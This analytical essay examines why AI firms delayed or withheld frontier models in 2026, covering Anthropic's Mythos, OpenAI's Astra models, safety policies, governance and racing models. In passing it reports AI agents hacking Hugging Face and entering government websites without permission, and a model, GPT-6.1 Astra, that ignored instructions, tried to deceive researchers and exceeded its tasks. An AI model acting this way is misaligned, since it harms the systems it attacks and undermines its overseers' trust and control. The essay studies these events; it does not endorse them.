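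In June Anthropic released a safer version, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The public therefore waited eight to twelve weeks, depending on the release date in June, and got a more restricted model than the partners had.

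Some analysts doubted Anthropic's explanation and dismissed such limited releases as marketing, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*. The security firm AISLE added to the doubts by showing that free, openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. But AISLE's researchers had shown those models the faulty pieces of code, whereas Mythos had to find them among millions of lines. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that this search was the hard part. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity, but this evidence suggests that the danger was also real.

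A shortage of chips is the more damaging explanation, because it suggests that Anthropic could not have served Mythos to the public anyway. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and it had cut customers' usage limits at busy hours. In a leaked draft of the announcement, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve". Mythos cost its users five times as much per unit of text as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. If it also needed five times as much computing, a chip running Mythos would have earned no more than a chip running Opus. In the month-of-delay test, M would then be about zero, and Anthropic would have lost very little in sales by waiting.

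A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain why Anthropic chose customers for the importance of their software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. A firm that was just short of capacity could have raised its price or started a waiting list instead.

Understanding AI also suggests that Anthropic was protecting its lead. Competitors copied the main ideas behind OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months of its release. Anthropic also reportedly kept its largest models for internal use in 2024, and later started selling them again, perhaps to compete with OpenAI. One fact that counts against this explanation is that two of the partners with access to Mythos, Google and Microsoft, are Anthropic's rivals, although the terms of access limited what they could do with the model.

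The choice of partners drew a different complaint, that Anthropic had favoured some of the world's largest companies. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan it was striking that everyone relied on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Anthropic answered that it had briefed the US government from the start. There is also a practical case for choosing large companies, since one repair to a common browser or operating system protects everyone who installs the update.

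Some security specialists, many of whom work on open-source software, thought the delay was dangerous. They argued that every defender should have Mythos, not only Anthropic's chosen partners. A small project outside the programme could not use the model to check its own code. The counterargument is that a general release would also have given attackers the model while nearly all the flaws were still unfixed.

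Which side was right depends mainly on how soon attackers would have had similar tools without Mythos. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought it naive to assume that others could not get similar results very soon. The head of another security firm said Anthropic's own staff expected comparable abilities to become widely available in six to 18 months. If that estimate was right, a wait of two or three months gave the partners a useful head start and did only modest harm to everyone else, but the excluded defenders were losing time they needed if Eriksen was right.

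### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the top danger level in OpenAI's internal safety policy. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. It did not suggest that it might shelve Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that the company would eventually release it.

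OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive plans started getting it a day later, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026).

The launch came 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI had published no launch date, so some of those days might have passed anyway. But after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it had already paused part of Astra's training for two weeks, so Astra may have been more than 27 days behind its original schedule.

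OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some idea of how much safety improved. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with prohibited hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a trap based on the Hugging Face hack, with safeguards off, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These figures compare two different models, so they don't separate what OpenAI gained during the delay from what Astra could already do. This makes them a poor guide to q, the fall in danger that a month of waiting brings.

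OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research, and puts the computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Staff could still use Astra for work that met the new rules, so OpenAI gave up sales but kept part of the model's value.

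OpenAI also held back the strongest cybersecurity functions after the launch, giving them first to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to other defenders later. It warned that the public version's safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security. A firm's caution can therefore still burden customers after a model is released, as when a false alarm makes them lose a long task.

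Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cancelled the launch planned for October. In internal tests, the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

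OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI compared it with its "predecessor" GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that GPT-6.1 never went on sale. GPT-6.2 may be a repaired 6.1, in which case 6.1 was delayed, or a separate model, in which case 6.1 was cancelled. Either way, customers waited for an improvement, and they had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI had a new flagship less than a month old, so skipping a version cost it less than delaying the first Astra would have.

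OpenAI was also pausing training at the time. It had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without permission. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company later said it had resumed internal use of its most advanced systems as well as training, so the pause had also applied to use by OpenAI's own staff, which is unusual.

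OpenAI has abandoned at least one system. A second unreleased model, which the company has not publicly named, played a key role in the Hugging Face hack alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay describing several delays at Anthropic, and some news reports confused them. The six-week delay in the essay applied to training, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, begins by saying that the company was pausing the release of its latest model.

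Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Its CEO, Amodei, gave the length of the delay as "at least six weeks, from November to January", as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to protect the model's files better and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would postpone training further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

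The other delays affected finished models. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for misuse) were not good enough. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

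Postponing training is restraint if it costs the firm something, though it isn't withholding in the strict sense because the model does not exist yet. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. As a rough estimate based on Gan's racing scenario, if each month of delay costs a firm 2.75% of its expected value, six weeks cost about 3.8%, or $57 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The true cost is probably lower, because Anthropic can use the chips meant for pretraining to serve customers or run experiments in the meantime, and because OpenAI had recently paused some of its own training.

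Anthropic could also afford to wait. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock-market launch on 19 November, the largest on record. The money doesn't explain why Anthropic would choose to fall behind, though.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has made such decisions "at many points", giving up revenue or much of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

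### Delay, refusal and the part played by rivals

The commercial reasons in this table are possible motives, not established ones.

| System | Stated reason | Possible commercial reason | Who had access meanwhile | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search at Google and Facebook (2010s) | Misuse | Protecting the brand | Some staff | Years | Clearview's sales did not end it |
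| GPT-2 (2019) | Misinformation | Publicity | Staff; the public had weaker versions | 9 months | Little sign of misuse; copies existed |
| LaMDA (2021) | Falsehoods, reputation | Protecting search advertising | Staff, later some testers | 22 months | ChatGPT |
| First Claude (2022) | Safety research, not speeding up AI | None obvious | Staff, later some testers | About 10 months | Rivals had narrowed the gap |
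| Voice Engine (2024) | Impersonation | Avoiding lawsuits | A few partners | More than a year | No general release in the first year |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Hacking, reckless actions | Scarce chips, protecting a lead | About 50 organisations | 8 to 12 weeks | A safer version |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Hacking, unauthorised actions | Advantage from internal use | Staff, outside testers | 27 days | Stronger safeguards |
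| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Unauthorised behaviour | GPT-6 Astra was still new | OpenAI's researchers | 50 days until a successor | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Unnamed OpenAI model (2026) | Took part in a hack | None obvious | Nobody, once deactivated | Indefinite | Nothing so far |
| Anthropic's next model (2026) | Security, alignment | Chips free for other uses | Nobody, as training had not begun | At least 6 weeks | Planned to end in January |

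Five of the ten cases ended with a general release of the system or a safer version of it. Anthropic's training delay was still in effect in early December. The other four look more like refusals, but only face search is a clear case of a firm deciding not to offer the public an entire kind of product. With GPT-6.1 Astra and the unnamed model, OpenAI gave up on one version but kept building others. Voice Engine falls in between because OpenAI never ruled out a wider release.

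Delays have also become much shorter, even though the models of 2026 are far more dangerous than GPT-2. The three language models that firms held back between 2019 and 2022 reached the public after nine to 22 months, while the delays that ended in 2026 lasted four to 12 weeks. The most likely reasons are that more money is at stake and rivals are closer, although developers also have larger safety teams now and may finish the same work faster.

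A rival's release clearly ended Google's caution over LaMDA and, by Anthropic's own account, helped to end its caution over the first Claude. The influence of rivals is harder to see in 2026. OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models when it launched, so OpenAI was not catching up with a better product, though it did have customers to lose. With Mythos, Anthropic had a written policy of delaying a model with significant new capabilities only until it had a strong argument for going ahead or had lost its lead. Either condition could explain the June release, since a safer version could have provided that argument and OpenAI was reportedly close to a model that might have ended Anthropic's lead.

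Face search and voice cloning show that a firm can keep withholding a product while others sell it, but neither product was central to the business of the firm that withheld it. Google did not depend on face search, whereas a chatbot that could replace its search engine threatened most of its income. An AGI would be the main product of any developer that built one, so LaMDA is probably the better guide to what would happen if a rival released an AGI first.

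The record almost certainly overstates how often firms eventually release the systems they hold back, because firms have a reason to publicize a delay that ended in a launch but usually say nothing about projects they drop. Outsiders know about OpenAI's deactivated model only because it took part in a hack that became public. Similar refusals could be common but unknown to outsiders. So could cases where a firm considered waiting but launched on schedule, and including those would make developers look less cautious than the table does.

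## Restraint from inside the firm: policies, owners, staff and shareholders

OpenAI held Astra back under a safety policy it wrote itself, and Anthropic and Google have similar policies. Such a policy can stop a release only if someone inside the firm has the authority and the will to enforce it. That depends on what the law lets directors do, who can replace them, how badly the firm needs money and whether its staff will object.

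### How a safety policy is meant to stop a release

A typical policy has three parts. A *capability threshold* describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. A required safeguard must be in place before the firm goes further with a model that crosses the threshold. A named decision-maker judges whether the safeguard is good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches High in the first area if, for example, it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development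 until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the process.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical under its Preparedness Framework. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some work on Astra continued in the meantime. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and, in the same announcement, judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The policy probably slowed Astra down, but OpenAI set the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided whether they were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness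 Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When tests suggest that a model has reached one, staff write a *safety case*, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't identify, then decides whether to approve it. Google needs this approval only before release for dangers from misuse, but also before high-risk internal use for models that could automate AI research. Neither rule stops development, although Google must secure the model's files. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, welcomed the update's new, lower thresholds for less severe risks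 but found the governance section thin.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on published argument. Every three to six months, the company issues a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Of the policy's four thresholds, the one closest to AGI concerns automated research. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost.

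It would also cross the threshold if AI doubled the pace of AI progress. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this second test isn't met when AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. AI could therefore be doing a large share of the research without meeting the test.

An AGI would probably cross the research threshold in all three policies:

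| Policy | Threshold for automated research | What must happen then | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could replace its whole research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Risk Report, with outside review if the public version omits important information; a delay only in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
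| Google DeepMind | Could do the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost | Safety case before release or high-risk internal use | An unnamed governance function |

### Clauses that depend on rivals

All three policies allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. Anthropic's has changed the most. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company split this into its own plans and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

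Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. If rivals are close and at least one lacks strong safety measures, the company says only that it would strongly consider pausing. This third case is probably the most common, since leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart and keep their best models private.

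OpenAI's clause is narrower. The company may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable ones, and if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's previous framework barred the release of any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The 2025 version dropped that scale and removed mass persuasion from the dangers that could delay a launch.

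Google may take rivals' models into account when it judges the risk of misuse. Google DeepMind reasons that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google doesn't have to disclose when it relies on this argument.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a careless rival's score 40. OpenAI's clause would let it drop no lower than 41, and a rival with the same clause would then have to stay above 41. Google's framework uses a rival with weaker safeguards as an example but doesn't require Google to keep its own safeguards stronger. Two firms relying on Google's clause could therefore each cite the other's cuts to justify more of its own.

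Anthropic argues for such clauses on the grounds that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Gan's model gives this some support, since a firm that slows down alone loses almost all its chance of winning the prize. A firm that promised to slow down whatever its rivals did might well break that promise once keeping it meant a heavy loss, but it could keep a conditional one. A promise to match careful rivals also gives those rivals a reason to be careful. However, the policies constrain firms least when competition is closest, which is when most race models predict the greatest danger.

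### What directors may give up

Directors of an ordinary American company have more freedom to sacrifice profit than people often suppose. Many of the largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts apply the *business judgment rule*, under which judges don't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal stake. A board that delays an AGI can argue that an accident would bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, and a judge is unlikely to recalculate how much risk another month of work would remove.

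The reason must still connect with the shareholders' interests, at least in the long run. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a scheme that the controlling owners of Craigslist, a classified-ads site, had used to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The owners hadn't shown that the scheme served the company's value. In the month-of-delay test, waiting cost the firm $6 billion and saved it an expected $1 billion. Directors who accepted those figures and waited anyway, purely for the sake of strangers, would have a weak legal defense.

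Directors can also be sued for ignoring danger. After contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, a shareholder sued the directors, claiming they had no system for monitoring food safety, and Delaware's supreme court let the claim go ahead (*Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Directors of an AI developer who never asked about dangerous capabilities could face a similar claim. But the duty is to watch for the risk, so a board that studied it carefully and released the system anyway would be much safer from such a claim.

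Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by what the company does. In the example, the directors could count the expected harm to outsiders as well as the firm's own losses, though even that wouldn't quite justify waiting.

The law leaves the balance largely to the directors. Only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An outsider who feared a reckless release couldn't use this law to stop it. The status therefore protects directors who choose to wait more than it obliges them to.

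Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. Its two founders have long held just over half the votes through special shares, so they could support a delay in deploying AGI that other investors disliked.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Public shareholders have almost no control over Anthropic, Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so a delayed launch wouldn't cost them money through such holdings. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company. Investors who wanted a faster release could not elect most of the directors or outvote the founders.

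It is less clear who could make the founders slow down. The Trust could elect new directors, who could replace the chief executive, but the launch might happen first. The Trust has more direct power under the safety policy, which requires both its approval and the board's if Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other firms' systems already pose. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

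Neither form of control is completely secure. The Trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow it to be amended. The founders lose theirs once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. The pledges reduce what they would personally gain from a rushed release, though they may care as much about the size of their gifts as about their own wealth.

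OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, leaving its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares in the business and Microsoft with about 27%. The foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Delaware's attorney general, whose approval OpenAI sought, obtained an unusual condition that these directors consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow it.

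On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, because a committee can stop a particular model without first replacing anyone. But the nonprofit is less independent of the business than it looks. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the reorganisation, and the Foundation's wealth depends on the company's value. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion if later share sales hadn't diluted it.

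### Spending commitments and the share price

A firm still has to pay its suppliers, no matter who controls the votes. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its third-quarter filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

In the month-of-delay test, Anthropic owes this money whether or not it delays, but the bill still matters because the company has to grow to pay it. As an illustration, payments spread evenly over ten years would come to about $7.5 billion a month. That is nearly a third more than Anthropic's monthly revenue, even before it pays any staff. The $81 billion from its stock-market launch would cover almost eleven months of these payments. Anthropic could afford a month's delay, but it might not be able to afford a year without a competitive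 new product, even under directors whom shareholders can't remove.

A falling share price adds to the pressure because it makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares. Yet Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the open on 30 November, after it announced that it had postponed training its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a gain of about $105 billion, whereas the earlier estimate from Gan's model was that a six-week delay would cost $57 billion.

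One morning's trading is poor evidence that investors like delays. The shares had traded for only six days, too few to show how much they normally moved in a day. If a typical daily move was 4%, a 7% rise would be fairly unremarkable. An opening move can also reverse by the afternoon, and a proper test would subtract the move in other AI shares that day.

Investors had also heard rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some may have taken these as a sign that the company had a technical lead. Others may have been relieved when Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. He also proposed rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals and so limit how much its market position suffered from waiting. And the company still had its existing models to sell.

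The rise is at most weak evidence against the belief that investors always punish a developer for slowing down. Managers who hold that belief may be rushing unnecessarily.

### What staff can stop

The most dramatic use of staff power at an AI developer was against its board. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was reinstated within a week. Many of the employees also stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff.

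Staff have had less success in slowing a developer down. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees left in the few months up to August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman responded by publicly reaffirming their commitment to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Such reassurances cost a firm much less than postponing a launch. OpenAI did make one concrete change in May 2024, when it stopped using exit agreements that barred former staff from criticising it.

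Resignation also removes the people most likely to object next time. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both left for Anthropic, which strengthened a rival's safety work and weakened OpenAI's. Employees can object without leaving by signing a petition, such as "Pacing the Frontier", but managers can ignore a petition more easily than a resignation.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 led to a dispute over how far staff may go in raising safety problems with outsiders. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated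 Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the researchers shared. A developer has good reason to guard details of its security, which could help a thief or an attacker. But an evaluator needs people inside the firm to speak candidly, and employees who saw these dismissals may hesitate to do so, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. OpenAI had also dismissed two safety researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

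A reorganisation can weaken staff influence even if no one is fired. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven members to other work. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

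Anthropic's policy gives its staff more formal protection. The company must show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and investigate anonymous complaints, and it may not use contracts to stop people raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026 it had to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the rule because some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely.

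Despite these protections, several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, Nolan reports. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic has since begun moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. Critics may have influenced that decision, though Amodei presented it as the company's own initiative.

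Staff have leverage because they are hard to replace, and an AGI would make them easier to replace. A developer whose AI crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. Managers could then ignore a threat of mass resignation like the one that brought Altman back in 2023.

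## Agreements between firms to slow down

A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. If every developer accepts the same limit, none gains on the others, and the rivalry loss R drops out of the month-of-delay test. Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for shared limits in 2026.

Removing the rivalry loss may not be enough to make firms agree to wait. In the worked example, a month's wait costs the firm $4 billion even when R is zero, but saves it an expected $1 billion. Firms in that position would have no reason to sign an agreement.

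Firms that wait together also reduce the danger from each other's systems. Suppose three developers are equally dangerous, and a disaster at any one of them would ruin all three. If all three spend the month on safety work, the risk to each falls by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 if only one does. Each then saves an expected $3 billion, which is still less than the $4 billion it gives up by waiting. With five such developers, each would save $5 billion, and all five would want the agreement. However many firms take part, they still don't count the $4 trillion of harm that a disaster would do to everyone else.

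### When two firms would hold each other back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to improve their systems, from zero to a maximum speed, and can change speed at any moment. The *safety threshold* is the highest capability a system can have without creating danger. It rises at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' maximum speed. Once the more capable system passes the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

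The firms can *race*, which means going at full speed, or *pace*, which means advancing together along the threshold. In the simplest version, the hazard is the same however far a system is above the threshold, and the result depends on two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here *α* is the rate at which full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit, *β* is the rate at which it lowers the rival's, and *g* is the speed of the threshold as a fraction of full speed.

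Suppose that a firm progressing at full speed raises its own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that the threshold moves at half that speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by a net 10% a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, it grows by 5%, so racing adds 5 percentage points to each firm's annual profit growth. A leader that slows to the threshold's pace while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 percentage points, because its own progress adds 10% instead of 20% and its rival's progress still lowers its profit by 10%.

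| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Race, because both are better off racing |
| Between 5% and 10% a year | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% a year | Pace, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did |

The top row shows the same problem as the $4 billion and $1 billion figures. At a hazard of 4% a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is about one in three, yet both firms prefer to race and would gain nothing from an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

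An agreement is most useful in the middle row. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead can slow down while its rival catches up. By the paper's formulas, the leader ends up about 7% better off than if it had raced, provided that the rival then slows down too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off. So the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that the rival will follow. The firms don't need a contract, because each can threaten to go back to racing if the other does.

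An agreement to pause that would have held in one year might fail two years later, if the firms' systems are far above the threshold by then. A system above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up with it. For firms far above the threshold, a pause means years of lost growth and continuing danger, so they prefer to race.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold moved at three-quarters of full speed, pacing firms would give up less growth, so the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%. The result is less hopeful in Gan's model, where firms respond to better safety by speeding up.

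The table probably understates how high the hazard must be before AI firms would agree to slow down. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If progress changed profits ten times as fast as in the example, both firms would race at any hazard below 50% a year. The model overstates the incentive to race because it assumes profits grow at the same rate forever, but firms in a boom would still need to see a greater danger before they slowed down.

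### Why hidden models make pacing harder

So far, each firm could see immediately how capable its rival was. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new system in-house for a fixed period before deploying it, so rivals learn of it late. A firm can then break the understanding to slow down and race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that it never loses.

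The longest delay the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. In the example above, with a discount rate of 15% a year, they can sustain pacing at a hazard of 7% if the delay is no more than about 4.7 years. At 5.5%, barely above the lower cutoff, the limit is only about one year. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any delay. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the 4.7-year and one-year limits would shrink to about five and a half months and five weeks.

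Anthropic planned never to release Model 2, so a rival could not have learned of it by waiting for its release. The paper proposes that firms commit to revealing internal progress early, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

Anthropic has partly done this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

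That is a fair reason, because the facts that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by reporting how capable a system is without explaining how the firm built it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But a rival deciding whether to hold back would have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which METR said often had several plausible interpretations.

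### From the petition to the White House Accord

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A week after the Hugging Face hack came to light on 21 July, employees of the main American developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

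The petition had 1,134 original signatories and soon had more than 1,200. Fortune (2026) reports that they include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

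Axios described the signatories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone is safer if all slow down but any firm that slows alone loses. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by racing whatever the others do. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a firm wants to pace if it expects its rival to do the same. If developers are in that range, even a public statement could help by changing what they expect of one another.

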